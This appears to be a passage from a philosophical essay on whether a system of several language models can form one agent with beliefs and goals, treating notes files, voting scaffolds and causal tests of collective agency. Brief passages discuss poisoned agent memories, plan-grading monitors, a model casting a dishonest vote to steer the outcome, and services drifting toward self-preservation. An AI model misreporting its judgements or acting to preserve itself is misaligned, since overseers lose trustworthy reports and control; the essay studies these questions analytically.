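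The written record influences the system more during long tasks. If the planner has divided a rewrite into 400 tasks, the next morning's call can only pick up where the work stopped if a file or the code shows which tasks are finished. Otherwise the system would repeat some tasks and skip others. Liu and colleagues found that agents did worse without a plan even on shorter jobs. Removing a phase from the plan reduced success even when the agent usually skipped that phase, and repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results. However, a plan can be necessary without revealing the purpose behind it.

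Designers can also make the record more influential. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes giving the model only memories that reliably improve its answer in controlled comparisons, rather than memories that merely resemble the question. In its tests, this method had the best task score and kept the agent from adopting any of the deliberately poisoned memories. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested a different safeguard, in which a less advanced model grades each plan for danger and the scaffold blocks any plan that fails, though this would catch only dangers visible in the plan.

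### Evidence that a file governs the system

To show that the notes file controls how the calendar system handles the 2009 format, an experimenter would need to make several changes that separate the effect of the line's content from the effect of its presence.

| Change to the line | If its content governs | If only its presence matters | If it is a by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Behaviour changes | Behaviour changes | No change |
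| Replace it with symbols | Behaviour changes | No change | No change |
| Reword it but keep the meaning | No change | No change | No change |
| Change "2009" to "2012" | The system protects the 2012 format instead | No change | No change |

The last change is the most informative because it should produce a specific new behaviour. Scrambling a file can make an agent worse at everything, but if the agent starts protecting the 2012 format, it must be using the content of the new line. This result would also support the second premise, since the system would be responding to the line as a human reader would expect.

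An experimenter should also stop the models from adding to the notes for a month while new complaints arrive. If the system kept adapting to the complaints, it would be storing what it learned somewhere other than the notes, most likely in the code and its tests. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) uses a related design for whole modules. It compares a full agent with versions that lack its reason graph or its veto, and with simpler agents whose behaviour varies through random sampling.

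Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim was ultimately about prediction, so an experimenter can test it directly. Three groups of people would predict the next month's changes to the code. The first would receive the calendar system's notes, the second would receive samples of how the same models behave with an empty notes file, and the third would receive both. If the notes alone explained the system's behavior, the first group would do as well as the third. The second group would have a better chance than the first of predicting that the worker will replace the date functions again.

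## Whether a group of models can hold attitudes its members lack

People ascribe beliefs and aims to groups almost as readily as to individuals. They say that a court considers a contract valid, or that a company wants a larger share of the market. The calendar system is also a group, made up of three models. If the models disagree about a patch and the scaffold combines their answers into one decision, the system may act on a judgement that most of the models reject. Philosophers were debating whether such a judgement belongs to the group itself long before language agents existed.

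### What makes a group an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency* sets out an influential account of groups as agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) gives the definition of an agent that List later built on that account. An agent has representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how the agent would like things to be, and it can interact with its surroundings on the basis of both. The definition does not mention brains, so a company's votes, accounts and policies can provide the states, and its staff can provide the capacity to act. List describes this as social rather than electronic hardware.

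The calendar system has candidates for all three. The notes and test results could be its representational states, and the instruction to keep the 2009 format working could be a motivational state. The scaffold and the worker's tools let the system act on them.

Other accounts base a group's intentions on its members' attitudes to one another. Fourie describes Michael Bratman's view that shared agency comes from interlocking individual plans, and Margaret Gilbert's that it comes from a joint commitment. Neither fits the calendar system well, because its models work in separate contexts and none of them has to be told that the others exist. List and Pettit's account and Peter French's require only the right organisation. French holds that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart and rules that turn individual acts into a corporate decision. The scaffold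 plays the same role for the three models, except that a computer executes its rules exactly, whereas staff have to interpret a corporation's rules.

List treats something as a choice-making agent only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, so his account, though liberal, does not make agents of thermostats. He also excludes a chess computer that applies a fixed function to each position, because a simple mechanical description works just as well. By the same standard, a scaffold that counts three votes and then discards them gives us no reason to ascribe a judgement to the group.

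### Three models and one patch

Suppose the calendar system merges a patch (adds it to the program) if and only if the patch is safe and needed. The scaffold prompts each of the three models, A, B and C, about whether the patch is safe, whether it is needed, and whether to merge it.

| | Is it safe? | Is it needed? | Should we merge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | No | No |
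| Model C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each model's answers are consistent. Most of the models rate the patch as safe, most rate it as needed, and most recommend rejecting it. If the scaffold takes a vote on each condition and derives the decision from the results, it merges the patch against the advice of two of the three models. If it takes a vote only on merging, it rejects the patch, but no reason for rejecting it has majority support among the models.

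This is the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes the usual version, in which three judges decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it and whether the defendant is therefore liable. Kornhauser and Sager observed the problem in court cases in 1986, and earlier versions go back to 1922.

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. No rule can give every member equal weight, treat every proposition alike, and produce a complete and consistent set of judgements for every combination of consistent individual answers. The patch example shows why for three models. A rule that treats members and propositions equally can depend only on the number of votes for each proposition, and "safe", "needed" and "do not merge" each have two. If two votes are enough, the group accepts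 all three, which is inconsistent. If they are not, the group has to accept "not safe", "not needed" and "merge", which is also inconsistent.

A developer therefore has to give something up. The scaffold can give the votes on safety and need priority over the vote on merging, or the reverse. It can also let one model decide, or leave the group without an answer. Requiring unanimity would avoid the contradiction, but here it would leave all three questions unanswered.

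The choice affects how often the system makes mistakes. Suppose each model is right about each condition 80% of the time, and all the answers are independent. If a patch is both safe and needed, the majority is right about each condition 89.6% of the time, so voting on the conditions merges the patch about 80% of the time. Each model votes to merge only 64% of the time, so voting directly on merging merges the patch about 70% of the time. If the patch is needed but unsafe, voting on the conditions wrongly merges it 9.3% of the time, and the direct vote does so 6.9% of the time. A developer who fears unsafe patches more than delays could reasonably choose the direct vote, although it may leave the group without consistent reasons. Both methods would do worse than these figures if the models tended to make the same mistakes.

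Voting on the conditions also rewards dishonesty. B thinks the patch is safe but unnecessary. If B falsely votes that it is unsafe, only A votes that it is safe, and the scaffold rejects the patch, as B recommended. A developer who reads the recorded votes would then wrongly believe that B considers the patch unsafe.

### When a verdict becomes a governing state

Suppose the scaffold counts the models' votes on whether a patch is safe and needed, merges the patch and discards the count. The system has reached a verdict and changed the code, but it retains no judgement about whether the patch was safe or needed.

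Now suppose the scaffold adds "This patch is safe and needed" to the notes, and later decisions have to be consistent with the notes. When a user asks for the patch to be removed, the planner cites the note and declines to schedule the work. The worker builds new features on the patch, and the checker rejects changes that would undo it. If the worker is model B, it is building on a patch it considered unnecessary. A judge who dissents in one case may similarly have to apply the court's ruling in the next.

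If changing "needed" to "not needed" in the notes made the system agree to remove the patch and stop building on it, the stored verdict would be a governing state; otherwise, it would only be a record of the vote.

Storing verdicts also means that the same three models, with the same opinions, can form systems that hold opposite judgements, depending only on the order in which the scaffold asks its questions. Suppose the scaffold asks one question a day and skips any that the stored answers already settle. If it asks about safety on Monday and need on Tuesday, it stores two yeses and merges the patch on Wednesday. If it asks about safety on Monday and merging on Tuesday, it stores "safe" and "do not merge", which together imply that the patch is not needed, although A and C both think it is. Months later, this second system might ignore users who report the fault that the patch was meant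 to repair.

It is harder to establish that the members still lack the group's attitude. B's next context includes the note that the patch is needed, so B may now give that answer itself. An experimenter would have to ask B about the patch with and without the notes in its context. If B defended the patch with the notes but rejected it without them, the attitude would depend on the organisation, even though B expressed it.

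Discussion can also change the members' answers before they vote. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas to consider alone or discuss in groups of two or three. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to benefit others, all six models found the harm more acceptable in a group than alone. Groups of people show a similar shift. A developer who polled the models separately could therefore mispredict what they would decide together. But the study is evidence that members influence one another, whereas the discursive dilemma can arise even if no member's opinion changes.

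### Whether a group is only the sum of its members

Some philosophers think that groups have no attitudes or actions of their own. Fourie cites H. D. Lewis, who argued shortly after the Second World War that only individuals act and are responsible for their actions. On this view, talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for the sum of what individuals do. In later terminology, groups may have aggregated agency but never conglomerated agency, which would belong to the group as a unit.

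The patch vote rules out the simplest version of this view, that a group holds a judgement whenever most of its members do. A defender can instead say that the verdict consists of six answers, two from each model, and a rule for combining them. This is correct for a single vote, since anyone with the answers and the rule can calculate the result. Flint and colleagues similarly used the choices of a population's members to predict which word the population would adopt.

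Because of storage, the present models' attitudes aren't enough to calculate what the calendar system now holds. The calculation also requires past votes, their order, and perhaps the answers of models that the developer has since replaced. The defender can include this history, so the dispute becomes one about explanation. If an observer can predict months of work from one line in the notes, List would count that as evidence of a real state of the system, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Someone who shares H. D. Lewis's view would call the line a convenient summary.

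Manuel Velasquez makes a different objection to corporate agency, which Fourie considers the strongest sustained one. He argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. In his later work, he says that people have intrinsic intentionality because their beliefs and purposes exist in conscious minds, while groups have beliefs and purposes only in an "as-if" sense.

This objection applies differently to the calendar system. Velasquez can say that a company's apparent intentions are really those of its employees. But if the three models are not conscious, they have no intrinsic intentions, so the system's apparent intentions can't really be theirs. Velasquez would probably conclude that the system has only as-if intentions and that the real ones belong to the developers and users. But perhaps nobody intended the particular merge that the vote produced, in which case some of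 the system's decisions would have no real intention behind them.

Fourie's typology classifies agency as legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Fourie calls three of the eight combinations conventional, three contested and two controversial. A corporation's legal agency is conventional, its moral agency is contested, and both kinds of agency are controversial for an individual AI system. A composite of several models could count as an individual or a collective, depending on where we draw its boundary. Either way, legal agency would not show that the composite has beliefs, because Fourie defines it as a legal person's ability to create, alter or end rights and duties through actions, intentional or not.

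### The Chinese room

John Searle raised an older form of the problem in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in a story in Chinese, followed by questions about it. The man matches the characters by shape and follows the rules to copy out other characters in reply. Suppose the story is about a customer who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant. Asked in Chinese whether the customer ate it, the man replies with the Chinese for "no", but he has understood nothing. He has done what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

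According to the systems reply, the man in Searle's Chinese room is part of a larger system that includes the rulebook and the paper. That system may understand Chinese even though he does not, just as a latch can store a bit although neither of its gates can. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

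Supporters of the systems reply object that a system inside a man can have properties that the man lacks. The memorised program might say in Chinese that it likes tea, while the man says in English that he hates it. The two answers fit different preferences, so we should not assume that they express one mind. List makes a related point about free will. He ascribes it to an AI system as a whole and not to the computer that runs it, just as he ascribes it to a person and not to a brain.

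The systems reply shows that a part's lack of understanding does not imply that the whole lacks it, but it does not show that the whole understands. To show that, Searle's opponents still need a theory of what understanding is and a reason to think that the whole room satisfies it.

The parts of a composite system may be more capable than the man in Searle's Chinese room, and the whole may have failings that no part shares. Each of the three models gave an internally consistent assessment of the patch, but a majority vote on every question produced a contradiction. Good evidence that the component models understand their tasks would therefore not show that the system understands its task.

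### Marionettes, novelists and companies

If a state only has to play the right role to count as a belief or desire, fictional characters might seem to have minds. In their paper on AI wellbeing, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a novelist who gives her characters detailed beliefs and desires, then works out at each step what they would do. Her imagination is a kind of simulation, in which a character's imagined desire determines what the character does next, much as a stored setting can determine text size in an ordinary program.

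To exclude such characters, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that only real things can have beliefs and desires. They then propose what can be called the Reality Requirement, that something has no mental states of its own if each of its behaviours is explained by another agent's beliefs and desires about that behaviour. A marionette could move exactly like an angry person, but every movement is explained by what the puppeteer wants it to do.

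Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think corporations lack beliefs and desires too, and that talk of Microsoft's beliefs and desires is only a useful fiction. If Microsoft sues Google, some lawyer has to file the papers, and the explanation of the filing includes that lawyer's beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. They accept that a company's behaviour can be hard to predict from the mind of any one employee, but they hold that each of its actions is like a marionette's, because explaining it involves the beliefs of a person who carries it out.

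Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's larger argument requires language agents to pass the test, but the Smallville characters may be too similar to the novelist's characters to do so. The component model received a description of John Lin and his situation and wrote what he would do next. If the model had beliefs about John's behaviour, those beliefs would help explain everything he did, and he would have no mind of his own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that language models by themselves have stable enough desires to be agents, which helps their case. But stronger evidence that component models have beliefs would weaken the case for the agents built from them. Current scaffolds also give a model information about which system it is running in, which makes the model more likely to represent that system's behaviour.

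Part of the motive for the Reality Requirement is to avoid the conclusion that companies have wellbeing, which its proponents call unwelcome. *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* (Takahashi, 2026) defends group wellbeing against the objection that wellbeing requires consciousness. Someone who accepts that defence has less reason to adopt the Reality Requirement, but would still need to explain the cases of the marionette and the novelist's characters.

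### Whether a planner is a puppeteer

Suppose the calendar system's planner writes "Publish version 4 on Friday", and the rest of the system carries out the plan. If the component models have no beliefs or desires, no component's attitudes explain the release, and the system passes the Reality Requirement. But if the planner has beliefs about what the system will do, those beliefs help explain the release, and the system seems to fail the requirement, as Microsoft does.

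However, a marionette contributes nothing to the puppeteer's decisions, whereas the planner's decisions depend on notes from the other models. If the checker had recorded a serious bug, the planner might have delayed the release. List and Pettit's account gives a similar answer for corporations. Through its organisation, a company can form and maintain attitudes that differ from those of its members, who then act on them. The lawyer who files a company's lawsuit may personally oppose it. A different lawyer would have filed the same lawsuit, and this one would have filed nothing if the company had decided not to sue. By List's test of difference-making, the company's decision explains the lawsuit better than the lawyer's state of mind does. List also cites Kendy Hess, who answers the charge that corporations are puppets by saying that they act from their own "actional springs".

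Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the company's decision came from directors who had beliefs about what the company should do. This is true of many decisions, but a group that votes only on conditions can reach a decision without such beliefs. Suppose the three models vote only on whether the patch is safe and whether it is needed, and the scaffold never mentions merging. An ordinary program then merges the patch because a majority voted yes on each question. No model needs to have any belief about merging, and the programmer who wrote the rule had never heard of this patch. This action passes the Reality Requirement even if all three models have minds.

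The result changes if the scaffold has a model do the last step, instructing it, "The vote passed, so merge the patch." That model now has the lawyer's role, and its beliefs about the merge help explain why the merge happened. But replacing that model with a few lines of code does not seem enough to give the system a mind, and Microsoft would not come closer to having a mind by automating its legal paperwork. The Reality Requirement therefore seems to depend on a detail that should not matter, even if it gives the right result for marionettes.

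The result also depends on how we describe the behaviour. The man in the Chinese room believes that he should write a certain shape, and that belief explains the mark on the paper. But he has no belief about the hamburger, so nothing in his mind explains why the room gave the right answer about it. The room therefore fails the test if we describe its behaviour as writing shapes, but may pass if we describe it as answering questions.

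It is also unclear whose mental state the planner's decision is. The Reality Requirement concerns the mental states of other entities, and a woman's intention to raise her arm does not stop the action from being hers. If the planner's decision counts as the system's own, as a board's vote counts as the company's, the explanation need not involve any other entity's beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would need a reason to treat the planner as a separate entity rather than part of the agent. Running on separate weights would not be enough, since the component model in a Smallville character is just as distinct from the scaffold and the memory stream.

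### Whether the parts have to care

*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, develops and defends a suggestion Daniel Dennett made late in his career, that a system cares about something only if it consists of parts that care in simpler ways. On this view, a system whose parts cared about nothing could not really care about anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold nearly the opposite view of the parts, since they treat employees' beliefs about a company's actions as an obstacle to the company having a mind.

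The abstract contrasts a typical corporation with a volunteer club. The corporation still aims at profit after replacing an employee, but the club's aims change when members join or leave, because they are a compromise between what the members want. It is also harder to trick the club into thinking its aims have been met. Someone might fool the corporation by altering figures in a spreadsheet, but would have to fool the club's members separately.

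A developer could make the same comparison with the calendar system by replacing one model at a time. If the system kept protecting the 2009 format because the line was still in the notes, it would be like the corporation. List and Pettit could cite this as evidence that the attitude belongs to the organisation. A desire homuncularist would take it as a sign that the models only serve the goal. The experiment would show where the goal is stored, but not whether the system cares about it.

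The developer could also test how easily the system is fooled. Suppose it stops repairing the 2009 format when a file lists zero user complaints. An experimenter could enter a false zero and see whether repairs stop. If each model relied on a different source, such as complaints, test results or download figures, one false number would be less likely to stop repairs. That would make the goal more robust, but it would be weak evidence that the models cared, because three thermometers are also harder to fool than one.

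## A causal test for when several models form one agent

Replacing the calendar system's models one at a time can show where a goal is stored, but not whether the three models together are one agent with that goal. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a mathematical test for this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They call a group a collective agent if we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. The group needs no leader, so a school of fish avoiding a predator could qualify. A group's members may even want different things, as buyers and sellers in a market do.

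This test is close to interpretationism. The main difference is that predictions made by treating the group as one agent must still be right after someone intervenes on the group or its surroundings. Unlike richer accounts, the test does not require members to have intentions about one another.

### Variables and the mechanisms that set them

The test uses a causal model with two kinds of variable. Object variables stand for what happens, such as a player's choice in a game. Each object variable has a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule that determines its value, such as the player's probability of making each choice.

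Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a standard game in which two players separately choose between the opera and a football match. If both choose the opera, the first player gets 2 points and the second gets 1. If both choose football, the points are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets any. The object variables are the two choices and the points. The mechanisms are each player's probability of choosing the opera and the rules for awarding points.

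Mechanisms can depend on other mechanisms. If the second player becomes certain to choose football, the first player's best policy is also football. The policies are in equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing only their own policy. This game has three equilibria: both players choose the opera, both choose football, or the first chooses the opera two thirds of the time and the second chooses it one third of the time.

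### When a mechanism counts as an agent

A utility function *U* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Let *c* be the setting of all the other mechanisms. A policy *s* is a best response if no other policy gives a higher expected utility in that setting:

s ∈ argmax_{s′} E(U | s′, c)

Jørgensen and colleagues count a mechanism as an agent with utility *U* if it produces a best response in every possible setting *c*. This includes settings that arise only if someone creates them, so watching the system in its usual surroundings is not enough.

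As it stands, the definition counts every mechanism as an agent. If *U* is 7 whatever happens, every policy does equally well, so every mechanism always gives a best response, even one that ignores its surroundings. Describing such a mechanism as an agent is consistent with anything it might do, so the description doesn't help predict its behavior.

To exclude these cases, Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, *c* and *c′*:

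P_c(S | inputs) ≠ P_c′(S | inputs)

*S* is the agent's action, and the inputs are the same on both sides. Suppose the calendar system's planner receives the same bug report in two versions of the world, one where thousands of people use the 2009 format and one where nobody does. A planner that always treats the report the same way has a fixed rule. If its treatment of the report depends on how the world works, the planner may be a non-trivial agent, provided each response is also the best one for some utility function.

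### Matching two descriptions

A causal abstraction is a simple causal model that gives the same answers about interventions as a more detailed one. For the calendar system, the detailed model *M* would contain the planner, worker and checker separately, and the simple model *M** would contain one agent. Two translations connect them. The function τ summarises what happens in the detailed model, and ω converts an intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simple one. If *V* and *V** are the object variables of the two models, the condition for every intervention *y* that ω covers is:

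P(τ(V) | M, y) = P(V* | M*, ω(y))

Intervening in the low-level model and then summarising the result must give the same result as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the high-level model. If a model has several equilibria, the whole set of possible results must match. The two models must also agree when nobody intervenes.

Suppose an experimenter moves most of the calendar program's users from the 2009 format to the 2012 format. For the left side of the equation, they run the three models for several simulated months and record whether the program still supports the 2009 format. For the right side, they calculate what a single agent would do if it wanted to serve as many users as possible for the least work. The calculation has to match the recorded result for this change and for others, such as an increase in the work needed to maintain the old format.

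Since language models sample their outputs, an exact match is unlikely. For example, the single agent might always drop the format, while the real system drops it in 92% of runs. Jørgensen and colleagues allow for approximate abstractions but leave the choice of error measure to the application, so whoever applies the test has to decide whether 92% is close enough.

### An actor and a critic

Actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, show how a whole can pursue a goal, in this case high reward, that neither of its parts pursues. The critic's objective is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, whether that reward is high or low. The actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, so it responds only to the prediction and not to the true reward.

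In the version that Jørgensen and colleagues analyse, the actor chooses action 0 or action 1, which leads to state 0 or state 1, which may bring a reward. Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities that actions 0 and 1 lead to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. An accurate critic predicts:

Q(0) = (1 − s₀)r₀ + s₀r₁

Q(1) = (1 − s₁)r₀ + s₁r₁

Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3 and action 1 leads there with probability 0.6. An experimenter then swaps the rewards of the two states.

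| | Original rewards | Swapped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reward in state 0 | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of reward in state 1 | 90% | 20% |
| Critic's prediction for action 0 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Critic's prediction for action 1 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Actor's choice | Action 1 | Action 0 |

A single agent that maximised the true reward would make the same choice in each column. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every setting of the four probabilities, so the single-agent model is a valid abstraction. The model also explains how the system as a whole can seem to have an incentive to influence the state, although neither the actor nor the critic appears to have one under a standard method for finding incentives from a causal diagram. Earlier researchers had proposed the single-agent diagram without giving an argument for it.

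The result covers changes to the states and rewards but not to the critic, which has no counterpart in the simple model. If someone fixed the critic's predictions at 0.9 for action 0 and 0.1 for action 1, the actor would choose action 0 even when action 1 brought more reward. The combined system pursues the reward only while the critic's predictions track it. Anyone claiming that the calendar system is one agent would similarly need to list the changes under which it stays one.

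### Why a shared goal is not enough

Jørgensen and colleagues also give an example of two agents that have exactly the same goal and still fail the test. To adapt it to the calendar system, suppose the planner and the worker each choose between an old and a new way of storing dates. Each gets 1 point if both choose the old way, 2 if both choose the new way, and none if they differ.

If both use the old way, neither gains by switching alone, so they can keep using it indefinitely. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick the new way. The single-agent model is therefore not a valid abstraction, because it has only one possible result while the detailed model has two.

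If each instead assumes that the other will adapt, both pick the new way and the pair passes the test. So whether members form a collective agent can depend on how they reason about one another, as well as on what they want. Jørgensen and colleagues note that this may matter especially for AI agents, which can interact with copies of themselves.

### A simulated vote on pollution

To see how far a group's voting rule affects the result, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was:

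U = aq − bq² − dQ²

Here *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary between citizens. The researchers then reduced *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, to see whether a model with five national agents could predict the new pollution levels without representing each citizen.

The national agents had utilities of the same form, with parameters *A*, *B* and *D*. The best response for country *c* is:

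q_c = A_c / (2B_c) − (D_c / B_c)Q

The researchers estimated D_c/B_c separately. To estimate A_c/B_c for each country, they trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to the citizens' preferences and tested it on 500 new sets. Their baseline was the pollution levels from before the changes, averaged over many draws when the voting rule was random.

They compared three voting rules. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting uses payments that make it worthwhile for citizens to report their preferences truthfully, then chooses the level with the highest total utility for the country. Median voting takes the middle vote. The random dictator rule picks one citizen by lottery and follows that citizen's preferences. The errors below are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

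| Voting rule | Collective model's error | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting guarantees an exact abstraction. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, so each country behaves exactly like one agent. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the fitting. Median voting does not guarantee an exact abstraction, but the collective model still predicted its results well.

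However, low errors are weaker evidence of agency than they seem. The network could adjust one parameter for each country, using the preferences of citizens in all five. For any five pollution levels, some set of parameters produces exactly those levels:

A_c / B_c = 2(q_c + (D_c / B_c)Q)

The collective model could therefore do well with any voting rule whose results a network can learn to predict from citizens' preferences, even if the countries had no consistent goals. A stricter test would let each country's parameters depend only on its own citizens, then check whether the country responded to changes elsewhere as its supposed utility implied.

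In the random dictator case, the network was not given the name of the lottery's winner, so it could not predict the result of any one draw. Once the winner is known, the country acts exactly like an agent with that citizen's utility, but it has no goal that stays the same from one draw to the next. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a theoretical illustration and proof of concept, and say that they put simplicity ahead of realism.

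### A result that rules agency out

A developer may want assurance that a group is not a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this kind, Proposition 16. It says that a candidate agent in the simple model is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

- The simple model is a strong abstraction, meaning that every change to a mechanism above corresponds to some change below.
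- The mechanisms below that make up the candidate are independent, so each stays the same however the other mechanisms change.
- The summary of the candidate's inputs loses nothing, so inputs that differ below also differ above.

The proof starts with any two settings of the other mechanisms in the simple model. By the first condition, an experimenter could create both settings in the detailed model. The candidate's parts would follow the same rules in both, because their mechanisms are independent. The summarised rule would also be the same, because the summary keeps different inputs distinct. By the abstraction condition, the same result holds in the simple model, so the candidate must respond to each input in the same way in both settings. A non-trivial agent must respond differently in at least two settings, so the candidate cannot be one.

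The condition on inputs is necessary because a lossy summary can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose the calendar system's planner always schedules repairs for crashes and never for spelling mistakes, but the summary records only that a bug report arrived. If crashes rise from 50% to 90% of reports, the share of reports that lead to scheduled repairs rises from 50% to 90% too. An observer who saw only the summary might conclude that the planner had changed its policy, when only its inputs had changed.

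### Whether frozen models meet the conditions

The weights of the calendar system's three models don't change while the system runs, so the models seem to be the independent mechanisms that Proposition 16 describes. Whether they are such mechanisms depends on what the description counts as a model's rule and what as input.

| What counts as the rule | What counts as input | Does the rule respond to changes in how the world works? |
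|---|---|---|
| The weights, during use | The whole context, including the notes | No |
| The weights and the current notes | The day's bug reports | Yes, if the notes record the changes and the models use them |
| The weights that training produces | The whole context | Yes, if training in a different world would have produced different weights |

Under the description in the top row, the models have independent mechanisms, because a new note changes only their input. If the summary also preserves every difference between contexts and the abstraction is strong, Proposition 16 rules out non-trivial agency.

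Few people would want such a detailed summary, since summaries are meant to leave things out. Suppose the summary omits the notes and keeps only the day's bug reports. The system can then respond differently to identical reports because the notes have changed, and Proposition 16 no longer applies. The middle row describes the same system with the notes counted as part of its policy. This description is more useful for predicting months of work, and it leaves open whether the system is a non-trivial agent.

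The top row is also weaker evidence about language models than it first seems. A person would also seem not to adapt if we treated their whole past as input and the way they learn as a fixed rule. The disagreement is partly about which frame to use, like the earlier dispute over whether language agents are stateless.

The test would also miss dependence between models that arose in training if it began only afterwards. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to achieve objectives together. If one agent's behaviour in training affects what another learns, their policies depend on each other even though both sets of weights are frozen afterwards.

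### Agency from interaction

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers underestimate what whole systems can do because they focus too much on individual models. It also argues that a system can have a kind of collective agency when much simpler agents interact with people, tools and one another.

To have what they call functional agency, a system must generate actions that serve an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes so that it still serves the objective. They treat functional agency as a matter of degree. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it cannot adapt. A robotic gripper can update its parameters after a failed grasp, while a language model adapts only through its context and, in their view, learns correlations between prompts and responses more than the effects of actions.

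Putting a model in a larger system could make up for some of these limits. The calendar system's worker might have learned from training only that a certain code change usually goes with faster programs. With tools, it can make the change, time the program and find that this one has become slower. If it records the result in the notes, the planner can avoid the same change next month. The system then chooses later actions using information about the effect of an intervention that none of its models had from training.

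Miehling and colleagues count changes made through context as adaptation, so a system with frozen weights can still have functional agency. They study how a system finds means to an objective someone gives it, and do not require it to choose its own ends. Their position paper draws on research in other fields to explain how such abilities could emerge. The causal test is stricter because it requires one utility function to predict how the whole system adapts, rather than only evidence that the system adapts in some useful way.

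### Services that do not add up to an agent

Before language agents existed, Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a highly capable AI system need not be one agent with one goal. He described a collection of AI services that each perform a limited task, such as translating a text, designing a part or checking a plan. Together the services could do almost anything a general agent could, including developing new services, without forming an agent.

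Drexler accepts that each service can be modelled as a rational agent. But he points out that trivial agents easily satisfy the standard conditions for rational choice, much as a constant utility lets any mechanism pass the simplest causal definition. He also holds that a system of rational agents need not maximise any utility function. For example, the three models that voted on a patch each gave consistent answers, but their majority votes were inconsistent.

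His argument also depends on the tasks being limited. A translation system, however intelligent, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. Acquiring more computers or protecting itself from being switched off would waste resources it could use for the translation. Designers can also penalise such waste during development.

A collection of services may still show tendencies that resemble an agent's goals. Drexler calls these tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light. Self-driving cars, for example, avoid destroying themselves because avoiding crashes is part of driving well. Many services with similar local incentives could make the whole system tend to preserve itself, although nothing in it plans for the system's survival.

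A causal test could distinguish a tropism from a goal of the whole system. Suppose every service in a large system keeps backup copies because its developers rewarded reliability, and the copies make the system hard to delete. In a simulated world, an experimenter could make extra copies trigger an audit that shuts the system down, and let the services learn about this rule. The services should stop making copies if the system as a whole pursues survival, but if each is only following its local incentive, they would continue until the system was shut down.

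Drexler claims that a system of services need not be an agent, but some such systems could still be agents. He considers the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviour a real concern and calls for more research on how to avoid it. His argument also applies less directly to systems that keep one aim for months. The calendar system's calls are short and limited, but its notes connect them, so limits on each call do not limit how long the whole system pursues an aim.

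### Measuring coordination between language models

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for signs that a group of language models was more than a collection of individuals. He had them play a guessing game in which each agent proposed a whole number and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

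A group does poorly in the game if its members all behave alike. Suppose ten agents each guess 25 when the target is 300, so their total of 250 is too low. If all ten add 10, the total rises to 350, and if they all subtract 10 again, it returns to 250. The group would succeed if five agents added 10 and the rest stayed at 25, but the agents cannot arrange this with each other.

Riedl measured synergy, which is information that several sources provide together and none provides alone. For example, if a light comes on only when two coins land on different sides, neither coin by itself tells an observer anything about the light, but both together settle it. For agents *i* and *j*, he divided up the information that their current guesses give about their next guesses:

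information = unique to i + unique to j + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is information that either agent's guess would provide on its own. He also tested whether the group's total error predicted its next error better than the individual guesses did with their separate contributions added together.

Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received personas, with details such as an occupation, personality and values. In the third, they received the rules, personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

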